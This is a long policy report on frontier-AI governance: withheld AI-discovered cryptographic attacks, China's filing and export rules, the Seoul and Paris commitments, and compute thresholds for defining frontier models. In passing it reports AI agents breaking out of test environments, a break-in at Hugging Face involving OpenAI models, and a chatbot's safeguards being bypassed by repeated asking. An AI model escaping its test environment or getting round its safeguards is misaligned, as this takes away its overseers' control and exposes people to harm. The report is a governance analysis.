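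To classify information, an official must decide to do so, assign it a level and normally set a date for declassifying it. Those rules don't apply to a company's promise to consult.

The export disputes of the 1990s concerned encryption code rather than attacks. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher called Snuffle. The State Department treated both the paper and the source code as munitions, but after Bernstein sued, it conceded that the paper needed no licence. In 1994 the department let the engineer Philip Karn export the book *Applied Cryptography* but required a licence for a disk containing source code printed in the book. Bernstein won on appeal in 1999, but the full court later withdrew the decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but the Supreme Court never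 ruled on the question.

A paper describing an attack should be easier to defend as speech than source code, and a company that publishes such a paper is arguably speaking even if a model did the mathematics. Anthropic's computer-checked proofs fall between the two because they are both code and arguments that a mathematician can read. Working attack software would be harder to defend because export lists cover some tools for defeating cryptography. Export controls generally exempt published information, so sending an unpublished attack to a foreign expert for review may carry more legal risk than posting it online.

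### Holding back or publishing

Coordinated disclosure means telling the people who can fix a problem before telling everyone else. Anthropic did this with HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that had passed two rounds of expert review but that nobody was relying on yet. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK that Anthropic's researchers found with Mythos Preview. They told HAWK's designers in June and published in July, and the scheme was withdrawn 17 hours later, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum.

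A weakness in cryptography already in use is much harder to fix. No single developer can patch it, unlike the software flaws that the June order's clearinghouse handles, and replacing an algorithm everywhere can take years. The weakness may not stay secret that long. Two labs found weaknesses separately within months, so other labs may well find them too, including some that won't tell anyone. Secrecy is worthwhile only if defenders use the time to work on replacing the algorithm, and it doesn't protect data that adversaries have already copied.

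The best argument for withholding the method is that most defenders can start migrating without it. But they need to know how urgent the work is, and they must trust the agencies to tell them. The NSA's judgement is hard to accept on trust because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. In 2014 NIST withdrew a random-number generator from its recommendations after leaked documents raised suspicions that the NSA had put a weakness in it. Outside cryptographers could check the panel's reasoning about the lattice attack within hours of publication, but they can't check the unpublished findings.

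Other countries have a similar complaint. British officials got a briefing, while many governments that depend on the same algorithms may have learned of the problem from the news. If they are slow to replace those algorithms as a result, American companies and citizens who send data through their countries will be exposed too.

Secrecy also affects scientific credit. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out essentially the method that the inventors of RSA published a few years later, but he got public recognition only in 1997. An academic who publishes a weakness the labs had already found could face a similar dispute over credit, and the labs' refusal to give dates would make it worse. The labs could avoid this by publishing a hash of each paper, a short fingerprint that would later prove what they had written and when.

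Anyone who publishes a hash of an unreleased paper's title would need to add random text before computing it to keep the title secret. Before the lattice release, Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency founder who reported having been briefed, posted a plain hash of the main paper's title on 29 November. Someone had recovered the title by the next morning, according to thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. By then, rumours had spread that AI had broken RSA. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had an advance copy, asked why it had been left to "random folks like me" to reassure people about cryptocurrencies.

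The two weeks of private review were reasonable, but Anthropic could have prevented much of the alarm by saying early that the results didn't threaten deployed systems. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* (2026) recommends short, dated statements that separate what is known, what must stay confidential and what people should do. Such statements would also work for the unpublished findings.

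The labs are also strengthening safeguards so that their models won't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This protects the public against criminals, but it could stop university cryptographers from doing the testing that the labs call best practice. CIRG wants the labs to share what their models tried, which systems resisted and how much effort each attempt took. Even results from failed attacks would help show which replacements deserve more trust.

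For now the labs are right to withhold the methods, but they should set a date to reconsider. They should also let a small group of cryptographers, including some from outside the United States and Britain, examine the findings under conditions like those for sensitive biological data. The group could publish its view of the migration deadlines without revealing the mathematics.

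## China's rules and the attempts at international agreement

China already had a compulsory licensing system for public chatbots while Americans argued over whether the White House had created an informal one. The system mostly regulates what chatbots tell people, but in October 2026 the Chinese government also proposed export controls on the country's most advanced models. International agreements are much weaker. They carry no penalties, and governments keep secret much of what they know about dangerous models.

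### Registering a chatbot

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require companies to complete a government procedure if their services have "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes", according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). That wording is vague enough to cover almost any popular chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the procedure.

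According to AppInChina's compliance guide *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a company that develops, fine-tunes or hosts its own model must file it, while a company that builds an app on a model someone else has filed only has to register the app. The CAC had reported 988 filings and 598 registrations by 30 June 2026. At the end of 2024 there had been 302 filings and 105 registrations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* (2024).

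Companies that file must also pass a security assessment. Under requirements issued in February 2024, the assessment mainly covers the training data, the security of the model and the company's safety measures, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Much of the testing concerns answers that Chinese law forbids, such as calls to overthrow the state. The requirements set no limit on how good a model may be at hacking or virology.

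The CAC can take down a service that hasn't filed. Under rules described in Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), companion chatbots need a further assessment when they reach thresholds such as one million registered users. The same rules require app stores to check that a service complies before listing it. But these duties apply to services for the public, so a model that a laboratory uses only internally can fall outside them. They would not have covered the agents that broke out of American test environments.

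### The safety framework and the Cybersecurity Law

The government's fullest account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee called TC260 writes under the CAC's guidance. The committee published the third version on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

The second version, from 2025, warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training gives models dual-use knowledge. It also sorted risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on how people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates (SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*), but set no compute threshold.

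The 2026 version concentrates on AI agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026) reports that this version recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and having a person approve high-risk actions. Those precautions would also be useful in a laboratory's tests. The 2026 version also lists threats to state ideology and foreign export controls that cut off China's supplies as risks.

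Companies don't have to follow the framework. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), expects regulators to use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding but general. Its new Article 20 directs the state to strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and supervision of AI. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, found in its newsletter AI Safety in China that the article created no new legal requirements.

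Companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. Under the amended law, fines for the worst violations can reach 10 million yuan for an organisation and 1 million for an individual, according to Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime*. But the reporting rules don't require companies to disclose incidents publicly, as Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, so the public may never hear about them.

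### A frontier threshold in the export rules

None of these domestic safety rules defines a frontier tier by compute or capability. China's first such definition came in a draft revision of its export catalogue on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a model that meets any one of three tests, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026):

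- at least 10^26 operations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export

The compute threshold matches the one in Biden's 2023 order and the American state laws. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached it, and the largest had used about a fifth as much compute, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. Chinese developers are short of computing power and often build very large models that use only a small part of their network at a time, so the parameter threshold covers models that the compute threshold misses. A developer could avoid the parameter threshold by keeping a model just below 2 trillion.

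The ranking test is the hardest to apply. The draft doesn't specify who would do the ranking, or whether the top ten refers to overall performance, use, safety or training efficiency. A company might need a licence one month and not the next because a competitor released a better model.

The draft catalogue would also ban exports of gain-of-function techniques for pathogens and of certain AI systems that generate malicious code able to attack critical infrastructure. It would require licences for advanced tools that find software flaws. Unlike the June 2026 American order, the catalogue is public, so companies can read most of the technical limits.

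Comments closed on 15 November, and the licensing rules are still only a proposal. But since 16 October, companies have had to register transfers of any technology on the draft list. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses that registering is not the same as getting a licence. The frontier thresholds therefore already have legal force, but so far they only require registration.

China's Commerce Ministry also explained that installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export of technology, but selling remote access to it is not. American law leaves open whether remote access counts as an export, though US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick treated it as one when he restricted Anthropic's models in June. Like the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule, the Chinese draft controls where a model's weights go, so it does nothing to stop distillation.

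Technology that is already public would be exempt, and companies that want to publish new models could get automatic licences. The exemption gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The ministry describes the automatic process as close to "report and export", so it may do little to stop someone from publishing a dangerous model unless officials decide one of the bans applies.

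The draft controls technology rather than staff, but it would make it harder for a start-up to move its technology and staff out of China. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed. ChinaTalk expects that similar sales would need an export licence under the new rules.

Some developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities since the proposal, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. The draft probably isn't the only reason, because Z.ai had already delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety work in August, two months before the draft appeared.

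### What Chinese developers have promised

Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI safety commitments, according to an early 2025 issue of AI Safety in China. The Shanghai AI Lab went further and wrote a framework with Concordia AI that requires tests for extreme dangers before release (GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*). These promises are voluntary, and outsiders have few ways to check them. Colville finds that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policies.

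Chinese institutions have published evidence of weaknesses in AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reports that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. It also reports that Concordia AI's own monitoring found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

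### Content control or a licensing system?

China's system arguably exists mainly to control content. The duty to file depends on a service's influence over public opinion, not on whether its model could damage infrastructure such as a power grid. One prosecution under way in 2026 concerned pornography from a companion chatbot called Alien Chat. Years of filings also didn't produce strong cyber safeguards. Britain's AISI found that a user could get past DeepSeek's safeguards by asking again, according to ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from an Australian think tank.

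On the other reading, China has built the administrative part of a licensing system and can add security tests later. The CAC already knows who offers public models, receives the providers' assessments and can take services down. An American agency would need a new statute to do most of that. Kendra Schaefer, a technology analyst interviewed in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that China's own progress is the problem.

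China's filing system, as it works now, is better described as content control than as a security regime. To make it a security regime, the CAC would need testers who can judge an exploit or a virology protocol, and the power to examine models before laboratories use them internally. It would also have to decide what to do about open weights, which Chinese leaders value as a way to spread their technology abroad.

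### The Seoul commitments and the testing network

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and China's Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep those risks under control. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but checking whether the company followed it requires access to its tests and staff. Several signatories have since weakened their promises to pause.

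Governments separately promised in Seoul to support public institutes that study and test AI and to build networks among them. A network of institutes started work later that year, without China. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the association gave more prominence to experts who are genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk.

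Germany signed the Seoul statement, but its National Security Council didn't decide on a German institute until two years later, on 8 June 2026. LawAI (2026) reports that the institute began as a "virtual" body, using staff from the federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency, and that by early August it was exchanging technical information with Britain, France and the EU's AI Office. The government hadn't settled the institute's scope, legal form or location. Proposals for its budget start at about €60 million a year, while Britain's institute gets £66 million.

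Because Germany's Federal Network Agency helps enforce the EU's AI Act, developers may be as wary of the institute as they are of the AI Office. LawAI suggests that the institute share with the two agencies only general findings that don't identify a developer. That would probably help the institute get access to models, but it might then know about a violation and not tell the regulator.

Sharing results between countries is even harder. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same, and a developer may let a government test an unreleased model only if nobody else sees the results. The United States has also classified its threshold for cyber capability, so an American tester might be unable to tell a German colleague why a model crossed it. LawAI warns that, without its own capacity, Germany depends on what foreign institutes choose to share.

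British and American testers were able to publish their joint results on Kimi K3 quickly, partly because Moonshot was releasing the model for anyone to examine. The network's institutes can use open-weight models to check their own methods. If they all ran the same test on the same model, they could find out whose results were unreliable without exchanging secrets. They would still have to trust one another's results on unreleased models.

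### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 participants, in person and online, to discuss AI security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the resulting Paris Call. Signatories promised a common approach to testing for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. They also promised to publish "non-sensitive" results in a standard format in a public database.

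Developers also agreed to build ways to interrupt their models and to let qualified independent experts evaluate them. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on liability for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

The French government's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The Next Web counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed. China, Google and Meta did not, and neither did the United States, although its Treasury secretary took part in the meeting. The Call therefore covers some leading American developers but not the governments with the most power over them.

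The public database is the easiest promise to check, because anyone can see whether useful results are being added. But the signatories would presumably decide for themselves what counts as sensitive, so a government could withhold the results that other countries need most. It would help if governments listed the date and general subject of each test they withheld. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said at the time that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain plans to raise the subject again when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

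### The United Nations and the US–China talks

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported. No country has yet promised anything. Independent inspectors could count large data centres and compare incident reports fairly easily, but to check what a model can do, they would need access that companies have been reluctant to give even the EU.

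China will probably welcome the UN's involvement. In September its Foreign Ministry said the UN should play the main role in AI governance, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Colville reports in *China's "Digital Sovereignty" Push Against US Tech; Anthropic's Safety Trap; Kimi-K3 Kerfuffle* that China has also submitted a paper to the UN on "digital sovereignty", each country's right to choose its own technology. China is also building a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, and its Commerce Ministry has promised the organization's members easier access to Chinese technology. President Trump has resisted binding rules at home and seems unlikely to accept them from the UN.

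A direct channel between Washington and Beijing may matter more in an emergency. The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* reports that the two governments set up a consultation framework and a crisis line for advanced AI in September. The line could let one side explain that a runaway agent was not a deliberate attack. Its value depends on whether officials will admit to an incident, and Schaefer expects that China would withhold information after a serious one.

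The talks need people who understand the technology. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said that China had used earlier meetings mainly to gather information and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise. If both sides send engineers, that would be an early sign that the new talks are more serious.

### Allies and the June cut-off

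In June 2026, Lutnick's order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and America's allies learned that they could lose access to a leading model overnight. Days later, European leaders met Trump and AI executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in Évian. RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

The cut-off strengthened calls for "AI sovereignty", the ability to build or run important models without another country's permission. The European Commission had just announced a package to expand Europe's computing infrastructure and develop its own AI tools. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Babcock had announced plans for the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI doubts that such projects will bring full independence.

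Those doubts are reasonable. A European model that runs on American chips would still depend on Washington, and one that trails the frontier by a year would be less useful to European defenders than Mythos is to American ones. A hospital or a bank mainly needs its systems to keep working if a supplier disappears. It could keep a tested open-weight model ready as a backup, which costs far less than building a frontier model. For many allies, the best backup today would be a Chinese model, unless American or European developers release one as good.

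## Comparing the definitions of a frontier model

China's draft export rules identify an advanced model by a combination of its training compute, its size and its rank among other models. Other governments consider how much the developer earns, let an official decide which models qualify, or give the model a secret test. A good definition would cover the dangerous models and few others, and would let developers know before training whether it applied. It would also be hard to evade and easy to revise. No definition now in use meets all these criteria.

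| Test | Example | Tracks risk? | Knowable in advance? | Hard to evade? | Easy to update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 operations in the state laws | Loosely | Yes | Partly | Yes in the EU, no in California |
| Measured capability | Dangerous tasks in the 2023 US order | Well, if the tests are good | No | Partly, since a developer can avoid testing | Yes, by writing new tests |
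| Rank among models | Top ten in China's draft | Only while a model leads | No, it depends on rivals | Mostly | Updates itself |
| Training cost | $100 million in the final SB 1047 | Loosely | Roughly | Partly | No, if the figure is in a statute |
| Developer revenue | $500 million in California | Hardly | Yes | Mostly | Seldom needs it |
| Official designation | European Commission decisions | As well as the officials' evidence allows | No | Yes, if officials notice the model | Yes, case by case |
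| Classified test | The June 2026 US order | Possibly well, for hacking | Only by asking | Yes, while the questions stay secret | Yes, out of public view |

The tests that tell developers most clearly whether a rule covers them tend to be the least accurate guides to risk, because they measure inputs such as computing power or money. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from LawAI, points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Because this link to risk is indirect, a rule based on compute can easily stop serving its purpose.

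The paper also discusses a test that none of these laws uses, which would cover a model until regulators understand it. American chemicals law works roughly this way. A substance counts as new, and needs approval, unless it is on the Environmental Protection Agency's list. A model would leave the category once officials learned what it could do, so nobody would have to keep updating a numerical threshold. But someone would have to decide when officials understood a model well enough, and a model can be dangerous even if they understand it perfectly.

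### Calculating training compute

The rule of thumb that gave Evo 2's training compute works for most language models too:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model performs about two operations per parameter when it processes a token, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

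6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3, released that December, uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only the active ones count. It has 37 billion of these and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 therefore took less than a tenth as much compute to train as Llama, but it was still an important model. DeepSeek trained it further to make the reasoning model R1, and with R1 the company seemed to catch up to OpenAI's o1 within months.

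### Four models under each rule

The next table applies the rules to both of these models and to two others. One is Evo 2, the open-weight DNA model, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The other is a hypothetical model with eight billion parameters that a start-up trains in 2026 on 15 trillion tokens, many of them generated by a leading model. It hacks almost as well as that leading model, and the formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for its training. Some of the rules never took effect or are no longer in force, but they show how each design works.

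| Rule | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Distilled hacking model | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, reporting threshold | No | No | No | Yes, under the biology threshold |
| 2023 US order, written definition | Only if good at dangerous tasks | Only if good at dangerous tasks | No, too few parameters | No, its data is too narrow |
| EU compute presumption | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU designation | Not needed | Possible | Possible | No, not general-purpose |
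| State laws and FRONTIER Act (10^26) | No | No | No | No |
| SB 1047, May 2024 version | Probably not | Probably not | Arguably | No |
| Training cost above $100 million | Uncertain | No | No | No |
| China's draft top-ten test | Plausible in 2024, not now | Plausible in 2024, not now | Possible | Unlikely |
| Developer revenue above $500 million | Yes | Not public | No | No |
| $1 billion a year spent on AI research | Yes | Not public | No | No |
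| Classified cyber test | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Likely | No |

The hypothetical model is the most capable of the four at hacking, but no compute threshold covers it. The EU's presumption covers only Llama, which would not be considered a frontier model today. Evo 2 meets only the biology threshold, which has been revoked.

New York's original clause on distilled models could have missed the imaginary model too. The LawAI paper estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million in 2024. At the same cost per operation, training this model might cost around $1 million, well below the clause's $5 million minimum unless the teacher model's answers cost a lot.

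The May 2024 version of SB 1047 came closest to covering such a model. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that many operations in 2024. This performance test would have kept the rule useful as training methods improved, but no released model had crossed 10^26 in 2024, so developers would have had nothing to compare theirs with. Legislators later replaced the test, which would have brought in more models over time, with the $100 million cost floor. Models would have fallen below that floor as computing became cheaper.

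### Why a fixed number drifts

The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is five times the states' threshold and 50 times the EU's.

As the leaders move on, more developers cross the line behind them. In April 2025 *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast how many models would exceed each threshold:

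| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Count in April 2025 | about 30 | 2 |
| Median forecast for 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| Forecast range for the end of 2028 | 103–306 | 45–148 |

There is little evidence yet on whether the forecast is right. Epoch AI counted 33 models above the EU's threshold only a few months into the forecast period, and nobody seems to have published a reliable count since. The European Commission's list of systemic-risk models would provide a partial check.

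A separate Epoch AI forecast supports the general picture. It projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, though its scenarios ranged from 10 to 80. Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because they shared a main training run, so a law that counted such models separately would cover more models.

Unlike a fixed threshold, one set relative to the largest training run rises whenever a larger run takes place. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that a steady 14 to 16 models a year will fall within a factor of ten of the largest run. If Grok 4 is still the largest, that threshold is now 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B has dropped just below it. A relative threshold could keep a regulator's workload stable, but companies rarely disclose their training compute, so a developer might not know the current threshold. The regulator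 could solve this by collecting the figures in confidence and publishing a new threshold every January.

A moving threshold has a worse problem. If one company trained a model ten times larger than any before it, most of its competitors' models would immediately stop counting as frontier models, even though they would be no safer than before.

### The falling cost of an ability

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, an ability that needed C operations at the start needs C/g^t after t years. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho puts g at about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. An ability that first needed 10^26 operations would become cheaper as follows:

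| Efficiency gain per year | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 10× | 10^25 | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 50× | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

These estimates are uncertain because researchers must infer efficiency from a small number of models, many with undisclosed compute, and from benchmarks that developers may have trained for. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its high figure from a weighted average across ability levels. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found annual reductions from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×, and calls its method quite unreliable.

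The gains may also help big developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between a model's size and its data. Both changes bring larger gains as training runs grow. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A start-up with a small cluster may therefore get less than the headline rate. But the paper extrapolates a long way from small experiments and doesn't measure the gains from better data.

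Regulators don't need to settle this argument, because even if the training compute needed for a given ability only halves each year, an ability that once took 10^26 operations will take 10^25, the EU's threshold, in a little over three years.

A fixed threshold therefore ends up covering many ordinary models as well as the leading ones, while missing newer models that have a particular dangerous ability. Raising the threshold solves the first problem but makes the second worse. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, and tells them to take gains in efficiency into account. Those gains are a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to keep covering a given danger.

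*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would have to keep lowering the compute threshold, and that compute-based rules would probably fail if a single consumer graphics card became enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Such a card can do roughly 10^21 to 10^22 operations in a year. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling tenfold each year, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today would come within the card's reach in four or five years. The trend may not last that long, particularly if the biggest efficiency gains appear only in large training runs.

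### What training compute leaves out

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, weakens the link between compute and ability most directly. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. A law could add the teacher's compute to the student's total, but then every small model distilled from a large one would count as a large model, including a harmless one that sorts emails.

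Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, has also made training compute a weaker predictor of ability. When governments first chose their thresholds, developers spent about 99% of training compute on predicting the next token. By mid-2025, observers put the share spent on later training at 10 to 20%, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). The state laws and the FRONTIER Act count this later training, so the total is still complete. But according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused more on later training on a smaller model.

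OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. Epoch AI thinks o1 probably took more than 10^25 operations to train and o3-mini less, so the EU's presumption of systemic risk would apply only to o1.

A model's total training compute is also open to argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the compute that another model uses to write training data, or a failed run that the developer has to restart. If future models keep learning while people use them, the total will keep growing. Legislators could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently, and a company near the threshold would choose whichever reading kept it below.

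Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses to answer prompts. Reasoning models do better when they use more of it, yet *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold counts it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of performance should include it, since developers can trade one kind of compute for the other.

Simply adding the two together wouldn't work. A model takes about two operations per parameter to process a token when it isn't learning. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per simulated attack, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would use:

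2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 10^8 ≈ 8 × 10^19 FLOP

Training Llama took about 470,000 times as much compute as one long attack, so an attack would hardly change the total, though millions of people asking for recipes would add a great deal. It would be better to test a model with generous thinking time and regulate it according to the result.

### Compute as a first filter

Many defenders of compute thresholds accept these criticisms. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, want governments to use compute as a filter to select models for closer examination. They point out that compute is essential to training, roughly tracks performance and is a number that developers can estimate before training and officials can check afterwards. Because large runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold also spares universities and small companies. CSET's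 *Regulating the AI Frontier* makes much the same case.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the researcher Sara Hooker considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". How much a threshold's errors matter depends on what the rules require for models above it. If the developer only has to fill in a form or run some tests, including a few harmless models adds little work. If the developer needs permission to release the model, wrongly including one could delay a useful product.

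If a law applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn. A compute threshold can require testing before anyone knows the result, which removes that incentive for models above the threshold.

Officials need some way to add a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold, as the EU's power of designation allows. The state laws rely on the 10^26 threshold alone. Maldonado suggests that Congress have CAISI develop a definition based on capability and keep it current. That would work best as a second stage, after a compute threshold, because CAISI can't test a model that doesn't exist yet.

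### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate developers rather than particular models. Their sample text would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year or plans to this year. They compare this to finance, where regulators supervise banks partly because banking products change too quickly to approve one at a time. Frontier companies change more slowly than their models, and auditors already know how to check spending.

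They also argue that many dangers aren't tied to any one model. A spy might steal a training method, an employee might sabotage the safety tests, or a company might run hundreds of small models together, none of them covered by a threshold. The break-in at Hugging Face, which involved two OpenAI models, supports their argument. A law that covered OpenAI as a company could have addressed how it isolated its tests, whatever the size of either model.

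By contrast, the expert group that advised California warned that thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, such as its number of employees, could miss important companies, and suggested that training compute might be the most attractive option, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) agreed in April 2025 that compute combined with other measures was preferable for the time being.

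The start-up with the distilled hacking model shows why they worried, because both it and the institute behind Evo 2 would fall far below the $1 billion threshold. A spending test also goes out of date, since the price of a given ability falls along with the compute it needs. But new abilities have mostly appeared first at the companies that spend the most. A spending test should therefore catch new dangers early, but it will do little about them once the abilities behind them become cheap.

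It also works better than a revenue test, which misses well-funded start-ups with no sales. California widened this gap while drafting SB 53. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

Laws can use both approaches. Duties to protect secrets, supervise staff and isolate test networks suit company-level rules, since they apply to everything a company does. Decisions about releasing a particular model should depend on what that model can do, even if its developer is small.

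### Updating a legal definition

The United States had a similar problem in the 1990s, when its export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. According to the LawAI paper, the measure itself eventually became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective at best for several years.

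Legislators must pass a new law to change a number written into a statute. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust which developers it covered, but legislators replaced that power with the annual recommendations. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a House draft called the Great American AI Act largely follows the three states' definitions. Sharing a definition makes compliance easier for companies, but all these laws will then go out of date together.

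A federal agency can move faster than Congress, but it still has to publish a proposal, take comments, answer them and usually wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. This can take several months to several years. For economically significant rules, a White House review typically adds several months. An agency can skip some steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the 30-day wait for controls on selling AI chips to China.

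The FRONTIER Act would also add delays. Officials would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If efficiency improves 10× a year, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 300-fold over those two and a half years.

Courts have also become less willing to let agencies fill gaps in a law. In 2010 the Energy Department ruled that a "small electric motor" could have up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower wasn't small. The department won because judges then had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright* (2024), so a judge would now decide which reading is better. If Congress regulated "frontier models" without saying who could define them, developers could bring the same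 kind of lawsuit over every new threshold.

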